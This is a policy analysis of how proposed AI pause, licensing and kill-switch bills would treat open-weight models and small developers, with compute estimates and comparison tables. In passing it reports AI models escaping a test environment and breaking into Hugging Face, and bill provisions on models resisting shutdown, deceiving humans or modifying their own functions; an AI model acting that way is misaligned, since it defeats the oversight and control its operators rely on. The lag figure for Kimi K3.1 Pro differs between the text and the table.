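PauseAI has already published detailed limits, and people can reasonably take them literally. Someone who trains small models will find the billion-parameter example and conclude that PauseAI wants to regulate them. According to Astral Codex Ten, more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter supporting open weights in July 2026, so a campaign that seems to threaten small open models will have powerful opponents. PauseAI also can't leave everything to a treaty, because it urges individual countries, and California in particular,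 to introduce a pause now, and their legislators would need to know what to exempt.

A demand aimed only at the frontier would avoid much of this opposition. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that stopping frontier development doesn't require a ban on open models, because current ones are not capable enough to start improving themselves and the companies behind them lack the necessary compute. danielms works for a company that serves open models, and so has an interest in the answer. Still, the argument is consistent with PauseAI's statement that current models are not an existential threat, though it is harder to reconcile with a limit at the level of GPT-4.

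PauseAI could tell small developers where they stand by adding one sentence to its demand that gives a size below which anyone may train and publish a model without approval. The Future of Life Institute needed only a sentence to explain that its pause would leave existing systems alone. Alexander advises advocates to admit when a policy would harm open models. If PauseAI wants to keep the 86% limit, following that advice would mean saying that the limit would stop most new general-purpose open models.

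## What have other advocate-backed bills exempted?

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill in 2024 that expressly exempted existing AI systems. None of the texts from MIRI, ControlAI or PauseAI does this. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would pause work only on systems trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, but its ban on superintelligence might cover some existing models. The AI Kill Switch Act, which ControlAI supports, applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very expensive models.

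### Would fine-tuning Llama 2 have needed a licence?

In 2023 the Center for AI Policy proposed that the government license "frontier AI". The proposal's criteria included training on more than a trillion tokens and a score of 70% on MMLU, the exam that PauseAI later used for its own limit. The Center said on its website that the rules would affect only a few technical labs.

Critics in an online discussion pointed out that the token criterion covered nearly every version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Hugging Face listed 3,276 models under the name "Llama-2" at the time, and one critic read the proposal as requiring government review of each. Developers often train small open models on a lot of text to get good performance from a model that is cheap to run. Training a model with a billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens takes only about 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. This is below even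 MIRI's threshold for approval, but the model would have met the Center's token criterion.

One person asked what would be wrong with requiring a licence to fine-tune Llama 2. Others replied that nobody could enforce the rule. One critic expected that an agency faced with thousands of harmless applications would either scrutinise them all and become hated, or approve them all without looking.

One of the Center's founders, speaking personally, conceded several of these points. The founder said the Center would exempt existing open models, because recalling them was impractical, and would drop the token criterion for now. Clearly safe models that met the definition could use a fast track. The founder also changed the website's wording to admit that the rules would affect people who worked with the big labs' models. Critics replied that this group still numbered many thousands.

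The founder still wanted the government to be able to refuse models well before they became catastrophic. The founder argued that if the world halted AI progress, somebody might reach human-level AI by building on the best open model. This is a good reason to stop open models from improving, but it also counts against the promised exemption, because people could build on the exempted models too. MIRI's later agreement addresses this by capping further training of old models.

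### What the Center's bills provided

The Center published its Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024. According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section review by the blogger thezvi, the bill would have placed no restrictions on a model whose final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. Meta trained the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The whole Llama 2 family would therefore have been unrestricted even without the bill's grandfather clause.

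Developers of larger models would have had to register their training plans and test the models every month. If a model scored 80% on any of several benchmarks, they would have had to stop training and report it. A model in the "high-concern" tier would have required separate permits for the hardware, for training the model, for possessing its weights and for deploying it.

The grandfather clause covered existing systems but might not have protected modified versions. Developers needed a new permit for each substantial change to a high-concern model, and improving a frontier model without a permit could mean six months to a year in jail.

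The fast track was a form of less than two pages for applications such as self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting and image generation. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center, went further and wrote that the bill exempted weather models outright (Green-Lowe, in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*). General-purpose language models weren't among the examples, so the developer of a small one would have depended on the 10^24 limit.

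For open models above that limit, the bill mostly offered fair treatment. Open-source projects paid no application fees. Officials could not automatically reject an open model, and had to weigh the benefits of open development against the risk that nobody could withdraw a dangerous model. thezvi thought these protections meant little in practice. By thezvi's count, an open high-concern model would fail five of the eight criteria for deployment, because its developer could not trace users, keep the model out of countries without AI safety laws, prevent risky modifications or shut it down, and anyone could train away its good behaviour. thezvi, who supports strict rules for powerful AI, concluded that the bill should simply have made such models illegal.

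Green-Lowe stressed that the bill directed regulators not to disadvantage open approaches. But a regulator who applied those five criteria fairly would still reject almost every open model in the high-concern tier. The bill's liability rules were also no more lenient for open developers, who could not use openness as a defence if their model caused harm.

A year later, the Center's Responsible AI Act of 2025 exempted far more developers, leaving out narrow AI and anyone who spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). At MIRI's estimate of about $1 million per 10^24 FLOP, $1 billion buys about 10^27 FLOP, which is a thousand times the 2024 limit and about 250 times what DeepSeek-R1 took. But the exemption depends on the developer's spending, so a company as large as Meta might not have qualified even for a modest open model.

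The Center seems to have closed later in 2025 for lack of money.

### Could an existing open model count as superintelligence?

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, nearly three weeks before they introduced it. The summary they published that day, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence in two ways. One was a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. No small open model could do this. The other was a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed those of humans across a broad range of domains or tasks.

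The second definition is much broader than it looks, because it doesn't specify whether a system has to match an average person or an expert, or how many tasks count as a broad range. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that the strongest open models already match people at a broad range of tasks.

The words about easy modification matter most for open models. Anyone can retrain a published model, connect it to other software or merge it with another model, whereas only the owner can retrain a closed one. Before publishing, a developer would have to predict what strangers could easily do with the weights. A model that was legal when released could also come under the definition later, without any change to its weights, if somebody found an easy way to improve it.

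The sponsors seem to have narrowed their definition before introducing the bill. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the definition now covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, so one that only matches people would no longer qualify. Neither Stan's article nor Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions easy modification. The drafters may have dropped the phrase, or the journalists may have shortened the definition.

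The ban covers developing and deploying superintelligence. Someone who only ran a downloaded model at home would probably be doing neither, but a website that hosted the model's weights might be deploying it. The new AI department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though it would be unlikely to find every private copy.

### Who would have to pause?

The pause would apply to "advanced AI", which the bill's section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, Stan reports. ControlAI's licensing proposal uses the same figure, and under either plan a developer could keep training and publishing models like DeepSeek-R1. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, according to Roll Call.

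Some existing open models are above the line. In 2024 Meta published a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, after training it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The definition depends on a system's total training, so a university group that fine-tuned this model for a few hours could count as developing an advanced AI system during the pause, even though its own work used a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP. The drafters could avoid this by counting only new training or, as the European Union does, by treating small modifications separately.

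The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the department could therefore prolong the pause by leaving its posts empty. After the pause, companies that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter, and they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. A company that sold access to Llama 3.1 405B might need a charter even though anyone can download the model.

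Neither the summary nor the press accounts mention an exemption for universities, small firms or hobbyists. These groups would rarely need one to train a new model, since 10^25 FLOP costs around $10 million at MIRI's estimated price. An exemption would matter more to people who modify very large, older models.

### Dangerous abilities and long sentences

The sponsors have described the rules on dangerous abilities in several ways. Under their 3 September summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office the same day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, included systems with such abilities in the ban itself. The finished bill Casar presented banned systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics",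 Roll Call reports. These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions.

Removal would be nearly impossible for a published model. The developer could retrain it and upload a safer version, but people could keep the old one or undo the retraining. The summary refers to monitoring "frontier AI systems", so the agency would probably leave small models alone.

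The ban on precursor characteristics could affect more people. Even a small model can write a convincing lie, and a model that can run software can fine-tune a copy of itself if it has access to its own weights, which any user of an open model can provide. If the ban has no minimum size or level of ability, it could cover many harmless models. Stan describes a model's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign for the department to watch for, which would be far less restrictive than a ban. ControlAI's UK bill lists similar precursor skills but punishes work that materially improves them, not their mere presence.

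Anyone who tried to violate or circumvent the pause or the bans could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves them. The 20-year maximum is shorter than the UK bill's life sentence, and a court would be unlikely to impose it on a student who fine-tuned an old model. But the summary sets no lower penalty for minor breaches, and a student without a lawyer might well decide not to risk fine-tuning one.

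### Support, criticism and the bill's chances

Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said people "shouldn't be playing such games" with a technology that could go extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, expected the current path to end in an existential catastrophe (Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

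Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach". Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Neither objection was mainly about open-weight models. As with the UK bill, people could presumably still download foreign models that fell short of superintelligence.

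Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If both chambers don't pass it before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it in the Congress elected in November 2026. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, could also veto it.

### An exemption by cost and revenue

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut the models down. After a serious incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or causing at least ten deaths, the homeland security secretary could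 order the companies to use that ability. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill "a great step in the right direction" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company has duties only if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Journalists reported the same figures.

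At MIRI's estimated price, $100 million buys about 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1's training would have cost about $4 million and Llama 3.1 405B's about $36 million, so both would fall below the threshold. The real compute threshold may be somewhat lower, because developing a model also takes experiments and failed runs.

| Bill | Limit | Rough equivalent at MIRI's estimated price |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 | 10^24 FLOP | $1 million |
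| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | $10 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | $100 million of computing power, and $500 million in yearly revenue | 10^26 FLOP |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 | $1 billion spent on training | 10^27 FLOP |

A limit in dollars is easy for small developers to understand, since a developer would know if it had spent $100 million on computing. Calculating the cost at cloud prices also stops a company with its own cheap chips from reporting a lower figure. But as computing gets cheaper, the same sum buys more training. If the price per operation halved, the bill's limit would rise to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP without an amendment.

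The revenue test protects people who build on large models. A start-up that fine-tuned a very expensive open model would arguably be operating a covered system, because the original developer's computing power went into it, but few start-ups earn $500 million a year. But the test is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train an extremely powerful model and have no duties under the bill.

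### Can anyone switch off downloaded weights?

Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the ‘AI Kill Switch’ bill, as written, would not affect open-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He explained that once a company has released the weights, people can change them however they want, and the company can't fix their copies. The sponsors might still include open models in the bill's alert system later.

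The text does not exempt open weights as such. Publishers of open weights are not covered because uploading a file is not obviously providing a hosted service, and because they usually earn little from the file itself. A cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting someone else's expensive open model would be covered, since the definition depends on who operates a model, not who trained it. That company could easily switch off its own service, but its customers could then download the weights and run the model elsewhere.

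A company that both published an expensive model and ran a large paid service on it would be in a harder position, because the bill would require it to be able to "shut down such technology". If this includes copies on other people's computers, the company could never comply, and the fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. Large companies would then stop publishing their most expensive models. The more natural reading is that a company must be able to shut down only the copies it runs itself, since the bill refers to the technology "of such covered entity". California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, avoided the problem by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and adding the same limit to this bill would resolve the ambiguity.

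The cost and revenue figures could soon change. The homeland security secretary would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. Each update would have to consider the burden on small businesses and how developers make their weights available. A future secretary could therefore extend the definitions to open models without a new law.

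The secretary could not remove the exemption for people who operate a model, or offer it to others, "for personal, academic, or non-commercial utilization only". This is the bill's firmest protection for universities and hobbyists. The word "only" could exclude open releases, because most open licences allow commercial use. If the secretary extended the rules to publishers, a university might have to forbid commercial use of its weights to stay exempt, an option start-ups would not have.

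Under the current figures, even the largest open models can be exempt. If a company spent $5 billion on training, published the weights and earned nothing from them, the bill would not require it to be able to shut anything down.

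## How would a university, a start-up and a hobbyist fare under each plan?

The plans from PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI base exemptions only on the size or kind of work, so a university, start-up or hobbyist would face the same limits as a multinational company doing the same work. Most hobbyists would stay far below MIRI's and ControlAI's limits on computing power. Universities and start-ups would do well under ControlAI's 2025 licensing plan, but under MIRI's agreement they would often need permission and sometimes couldn't get it.

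### Exempting people or exempting projects

The AI Kill Switch Act exempts people by status, covering personal, academic and non-commercial use. None of the three groups' texts does this. Scher and colleagues would let officials exempt activities such as safety evaluations, an exemption that both a university and Google could use. ControlAI's UK bill would require judges to consider an offender's role and seniority when sentencing. A doctoral student who ran the code for an illegal experiment might therefore get a shorter sentence than the professor who ordered it, though both would be guilty.

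There is a good reason not to exempt universities outright, which is that some of them have enormous computers. The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer with 5,448 NVIDIA chips that are each about as fast as an H100. At the speeds MIRI assumes, it could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks:

10^25 ÷ (5,448 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 1.9 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 21 days

A company could also avoid the rules by paying a university to train its model. An exemption by size has neither problem, and it protects a two-person firm as well as a university. But it ignores how well people can cope with the rules once they exceed the limit, so a graduate student would have to fill in the same forms as a company with a legal department.

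Five examples show how the plans would work in practice. A result is "stated" if the plan's wording settles it, "inferred" if it follows from the wording with a reasonable assumption, and "undetermined" if the wording supports more than one answer. The results for PauseAI are based on its proposals of October 2024 and February 2025 and could differ under its April 2026 revision.

### A hobbyist fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model

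Suppose a hobbyist downloads an open model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

One H100 could do this in a little over an hour, for about $4 at MIRI's estimated price. Many hobbyists would use less computing power, because they train only a small set of added parameters.

MIRI's agreement explicitly allows the hobbyist's run without approval, since it uses about 1/2,400 of the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins. The hobbyist could fine-tune the model on up to 24 billion tokens before needing approval.

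The hobbyist wouldn't need a training licence under ControlAI's 2025 proposal either. They would need an application licence only to build on a licensed model, and most models of this size wouldn't have needed a licence. For example, training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. People could therefore probably fine-tune such a model freely.

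Under ControlAI's UK bill, the result for the hobbyist depends on what they teach the model. Fine-tuning it to write poetry would almost certainly be legal, but fine-tuning it to break into computers on its own could be a serious crime, even though both take the same amount of computing. The home secretary's precautions could apply in both cases, but nobody has written them yet. The hobbyist's home couldn't be inspected, because the bill excludes private homes from inspections.

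Under PauseAI's proposal, the hobbyist might need an international agency's permission for $4 worth of computing. The model is 70 times larger than PauseAI's example threshold for requiring approval of new training runs, and the proposal is unclear about whether fine-tuning counts as a new run. The pause itself could also apply. Meta reported that Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, scored 86% on MMLU, which is exactly the limit in PauseAI's February 2025 version. A hobbyist who picked a slightly better model would be training a system expected to exceed the limit, and would have to guarantee its safety. PauseAI almost certainly didn't intend this, but it follows from applying the test to all training, not just the training of new models.

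### A university trains and publishes a 7-billion-parameter model

A university group trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, and then publishes the weights:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

This would cost about $84,000 at the same price. Sixteen H100s could finish the run in 61 days, so the group could use a cluster small enough to go unmonitored under MIRI's agreement.

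The group would still need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, because its training run is more than eight times the monitoring threshold. It could avoid this by training on only 238 billion tokens, an eighth of what it wanted, or by shrinking the model to about 830 million parameters. Scher and colleagues state the approval requirement, but the group's freedom to publish the weights afterwards is inferred from the absence of a rule against it.

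The group wouldn't need a licence under ControlAI's plan, because the run is less than 1% of the licence threshold and publishing a model doesn't require a licence. The regulator could still ask for a safety case if it thought the model had any worrying capabilities, but a model this small probably wouldn't have many.

The UK bill compares a system with its own earlier state, which creates a problem for anyone who trains from scratch. A new model can't do anything before training, so a court could treat any hacking skill it gains as an increase. The court might instead compare the finished model with similar existing ones, which would make more sense. Either way, the prosecution would need an expert to say that the increase was meaningful, and a model of this size is unlikely to hack anything without a lot of human help. The group would therefore probably be safe, but this is an inference.

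PauseAI would require approval to train this model because it has seven times as many parameters as PauseAI's example, but the pause wouldn't apply. In 2023 Meta trained a Llama 2 model with the same number of parameters on the same number of tokens, and it scored about 45% on MMLU. Better data would raise the score today, but probably not to 86%.

PauseAI doesn't define deployment, so it is unclear whether the university would need a second approval to publish its model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, describes deployment as the phase in which a model "is made available to users and is used". If PauseAI's agency adopted that definition, the university would probably need that approval before uploading the model.

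### A start-up keeps training an old model

A start-up takes the hobbyist's 70-billion-parameter model and trains it on 500 billion more tokens, perhaps to make it fluent in a language that the original developer neglected:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^11) = 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP

MIRI's agreement would ban this run, since it would use about twice the 10^23 FLOP allowed for further training of an old model. The start-up could instead apply to train the old model on 238 billion tokens, or to train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on the original 500 billion, because new models have a higher limit. But the new model would be far worse, as it would lack everything the old one had learned.

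The start-up wouldn't need a training licence from the regulator in ControlAI's plan. Its new training uses about 2% of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Even if the regulator added the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the original model, the total would be about 6.5 × 10^24, still below the threshold. A start-up that built on a larger model could need a licence if the regulator counted the original training.

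According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the EU's AI Act counts all computing meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. California's SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned model as a separate model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, about 140 times what this start-up uses.

Counting the compute used to generate artificial training data could greatly increase small developers' totals. If a 70-billion-parameter model generated all 500 billion of the start-up's tokens, it would use about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token, adding a third to the start-up's total. Generating the university's 2 trillion tokens with the same model would take 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, more than three times as much as the training. MIRI's definition of a training run covers only the process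 that adjusts a model's parameters, so generating data wouldn't count towards MIRI's limits.

Under the UK bill, teaching the model a language would probably be legal, while teaching it to program would be riskier. The start-up would also be easier to inspect than the hobbyist. ControlAI's draft would let inspectors enter business premises, copy documents and test the company's AI systems. They could forbid staff from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results, but would have to consider how to minimise disruption to lawful work. Anyone who refused to cooperate could go to prison for up to two years.

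PauseAI's agency would probably have to approve the start-up's run. A hobbyist could argue that an hour of fine-tuning isn't a new training run, but the start-up would have a much weaker case, because its run takes two and a half times as much computing as the university's whole model. If the start-up began with Llama 3.3, the extra training might also be expected to push the score past 86%, and then the pause would apply. The pause probably wouldn't apply if it began with an older model, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

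### A company publishes a new model the size of gpt-oss-120B

The plans differ most over a company that wants to train and publish a new model using about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the computing used to train gpt-oss-120B. MIRI's plan would ban the training because it would use five times the limit for new models. Under ControlAI's 2025 proposal, the company wouldn't need a training licence because it would use only half the threshold. Both results are stated in the plans.

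ControlAI's rules would still affect the company when it rented chips. A data centre without a compute licence could have roughly 100 H100s at most, and training on that many would take more than a year and a half. Training on a thousand would take about 58 days, so the company would almost certainly use a licensed data centre, which would have to check the company's identity.

Under PauseAI's proposals of 2024 and 2025, the model would pass the compute and parameter tests but fail the capability test, as gpt-oss-120B would. The company could go ahead only if it could guarantee the model was safe. This is an inference, since it depends on a forecast of how good the new model will be.

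MIRI and PauseAI would both stop this company, but they would often disagree about others. Suppose one developer uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP inefficiently and expects a score of 75%, while another expects 90% with only 9 × 10^23 FLOP. MIRI would ban the first and could approve the second, whereas PauseAI would pause the second and leave the first to its approval process. PauseAI's test is closer to what people worry about, because the second model is more capable. MIRI's is easier to apply, though, since an inspector can count chips and hours but can't check a predicted score.

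The company might be guilty of recklessness under the UK bill, because a model this good at programming could have some of the precursor skills. Under ControlAI's draft, the court would consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the company had ignored warnings or test results. If the company had failed to follow the home secretary's precautions in a way connected with the risk, that alone would establish recklessness unless it could produce evidence to the contrary. A careful company might well be within the law, but its lawyers couldn't be sure until the home secretary had issued the precautions.

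### A laboratory runs an old model on 32 H100s

In the last case, a laboratory owns four servers with eight H100s each, worth about $1 million in total. It uses them to run an open model that predates the rules, and does no training.

MIRI's agreement would let the laboratory keep running the model, but not on its private cluster. The laboratory has twice as many chips as the agreement allows outside monitored facilities, so it might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, which is a fair view for most laboratories. But a laboratory that bought chips to keep patients' records inside the hospital would lose the main benefit of owning them.

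The laboratory couldn't easily get around the rule. Moving two of the servers to another building would leave 16 chips in each place, but the agreement forbids splitting up a cluster to escape monitoring. A broken chip would still count as working until officials certified its destruction. Any move would require 14 days' notice and approval. The drafters also want the facilities to keep AI chips apart from most other computers, though they say this isn't strictly necessary. That could be awkward for a university that has everything in one machine room.

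ControlAI's 2025 plan would not require a compute licence:

32 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 3.2 × 10^16 FLOP per second

That is about a third of the licence threshold. The laboratory would be below the threshold even if the regulator counted the faster 8-bit operations. The UK bill would also allow the laboratory to run the model, since it punishes people for operating a system only if that system is superintelligent.

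PauseAI doesn't limit how many chips people may own, although it wants governments to track the chips. It is again unclear what counts as deployment. If the laboratory's staff count as users, the laboratory might be deploying the model and need approval, but the more natural reading is that the rule covers releasing a model to the public.

### The results compared

The UK bill's precautions could apply to anyone who develops an AI system, so in addition to the results shown, it is undetermined whether the precautions would apply in the first four cases.

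| Case | PauseAI, 2024 and 2025 | ControlAI, 2025 licences | ControlAI, UK bill | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model (4.2 × 10^18 FLOP) | Might need approval (undetermined) | No licence (inferred) | Legal unless it improves a precursor skill (inferred) | No approval needed (stated) |
| University trains and publishes a 7-billion-parameter model (8.4 × 10^22) | Approval to train (stated); perhaps also to publish (undetermined) | No licence to train (stated) or publish (inferred) | Probably legal (inferred) | Approval to train (stated); free to publish (inferred) |
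| Start-up trains an old 70-billion-parameter model further (2.1 × 10^23) | Approval, or a ban if it should score above 86% (inferred) | No licence (inferred) | Legal unless it improves a precursor skill (inferred) | Banned (stated) |
| Company trains and publishes a model the size of gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10^24) | Banned unless guaranteed safe (inferred) | No licence to train (stated) or publish (inferred) | Undetermined | Banned (stated) |
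| Laboratory runs an old model on 32 H100s | No limit on chips (inferred); might need approval to deploy (undetermined) | No licence (stated) | Legal (inferred) | Only in a monitored facility (stated) |

ControlAI's 2025 licences are the most lenient plan for all three. MIRI's agreement is the strictest for the start-up and the university laboratory, but its rules for the hobbyist are the clearest of any plan.

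### How much university research would the limits affect?

MIRI compares 16 H100s to a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, but the comparison is rough and MIRI doesn't cite a survey for it. If such a cluster trained models all year at the speeds MIRI assumes, it would perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The laboratory would need 20 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the figure in ControlAI's licences and PauseAI's compute test, but only about a week to exceed the threshold above which MIRI's plan requires approval. MIRI's thresholds leave out "most household and personal use", as intended, but a well-equipped university laboratory would need approval for many of its larger experiments.

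Fully open research models, whose developers publish the training data and code along with the weights, show the same pattern. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models for studying how abilities develop during training, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Six of the eight sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters, took less than 10^22 FLOP each. The two largest took about 1.2 × 10^22 and 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, so they would have needed approval under MIRI's agreement.

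Some research might need those larger sizes. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that when OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its models did little better than chance at arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Newer methods get more out of the same computing, so a model below MIRI's threshold can do much more today than it could have then. Still, a group studying how a new ability appears as models grow might need approval from two governments to train the models large enough to show it.

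The more ambitious open projects would be illegal under MIRI's agreement. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI trained the 32-billion-parameter version of its OLMo 2 model on about 6 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is just over the limit. In 2025 two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters:

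6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is more than six times MIRI's limit but only 63% of ControlAI's. PauseAI's pause would not have applied to either model, since both scored well below 86% on MMLU, but the researchers would still have needed the agency's approval to train them.

ControlAI's plans would affect universities mainly as owners of computers. The University of Bristol's supercomputer, Isambard-AI, is more than 50 times over the threshold for a compute licence, so the university would need a licence and would have to check who its users were. Under the UK bill, the home secretary would probably designate the university as a supplier because the machine is so large. The university would then have to register all its users, even those studying the climate.

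### Research topics can matter more than size

The research ban that Scher and colleagues propose could affect universities more than the limits on computing. The ban applies to work of any size and covers funding, supervising and teaching, which make up much of what universities do.

The monitoring would also cover people who had done nothing wrong. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on neighbouring ones, and monitor where they work. The officials could also place auditors in some organisations that used to do AI research. The drafters estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, so officials could take an interest in a substantial share of academic AI researchers.

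The drafters expect some researchers to lose their jobs and suggest paying them to do other work. They cite a centre that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work after the Cold War. Because the agreement does not restrict applied research, a university's chemists might barely notice it, while colleagues in computer science might have to change fields.

### Would approval be hardest on small developers?

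A common objection to approval rules is that they burden small developers most, because much of the work is the same for a small model as for a large one. Suppose an application under MIRI's agreement, including the inspectors' visit, takes $10,000 of staff time. That would add 0.2% to the $5 million cost of training a model the size of gpt-oss-120B, if the agreement allowed such a model. It would add 12% to the cost of training the university's 7-billion-parameter model and double the cost of a run just above the threshold.

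The usual reply is that compute thresholds exempt small developers altogether. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues that regulators can use them to target potentially dangerous systems without burdening small companies, academic institutions or individual researchers. The paper's reason is that few small developers can afford to train a cutting-edge model, which costs millions of dollars and usually takes specialised hardware.

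The reply is convincing for ControlAI's training licence, because 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million. It is also convincing for the great majority of people who modify open models, if fine-tuning like the hobbyist's is typical. It is much less convincing for MIRI's approval threshold, which a developer could reach for $10,000. It fails for PauseAI's example of a billion parameters, because training a model of that size costs around $120, probably less than applying would.

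The article also recommends using thresholds as a filter that triggers closer examination of a model, not as an end in themselves. Under MIRI's agreement, by contrast, the start-up would need a special exemption from officials for its run, however much paperwork it filed.

MIRI could make approval easier for small developers without raising its thresholds. Officials could accept a short standard form for runs that use a well-known training recipe, and count a run as approved if they don't respond within 30 days, as in MIRI's earlier draft treaty. They could also inspect a laboratory once a year instead of before every run. Any of these changes would make it easier to hide a forbidden method in an ordinary-looking run, but hiding one would be hard in a run of 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP with published data and code.

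Small developers also depend on large ones. The hobbyist can fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model for $4 only because a company spent millions of dollars training it and then gave it away. Under MIRI's agreement, nobody could lawfully train a new general model on that scale, so hobbyists could keep adapting the old ones but would rarely get better ones to start from. ControlAI's 2025 licences would let companies keep publishing new models of that size, which would probably matter more to most hobbyists than any exemption for their own fine-tuning.

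## Would the exemptions hold as AI improves?

The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, is roughly as capable as the best closed model on the market in early September 2026. It can also turn most recently disclosed software flaws into working attacks. The plans exempt open models like the ones people already have, on the assumption that they are safe enough. That assumption was reasonable in 2025 but looks much weaker now, at least for misuse. Better training methods also let developers achieve more and more within a fixed compute limit.

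### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before a model's weights were published a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as well. By this measure, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November. The gap hasn't obviously been closing. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025.

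Others have measured the lag with different tests. The research group Epoch AI tracks it in *Open-weight models*, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, assessed GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compares results on 17 public and private tests.

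| Source | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall ability, Amazon Ergo (the best American open model) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability, average of the leading open models | 4 months |
| NIST, 2026 | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
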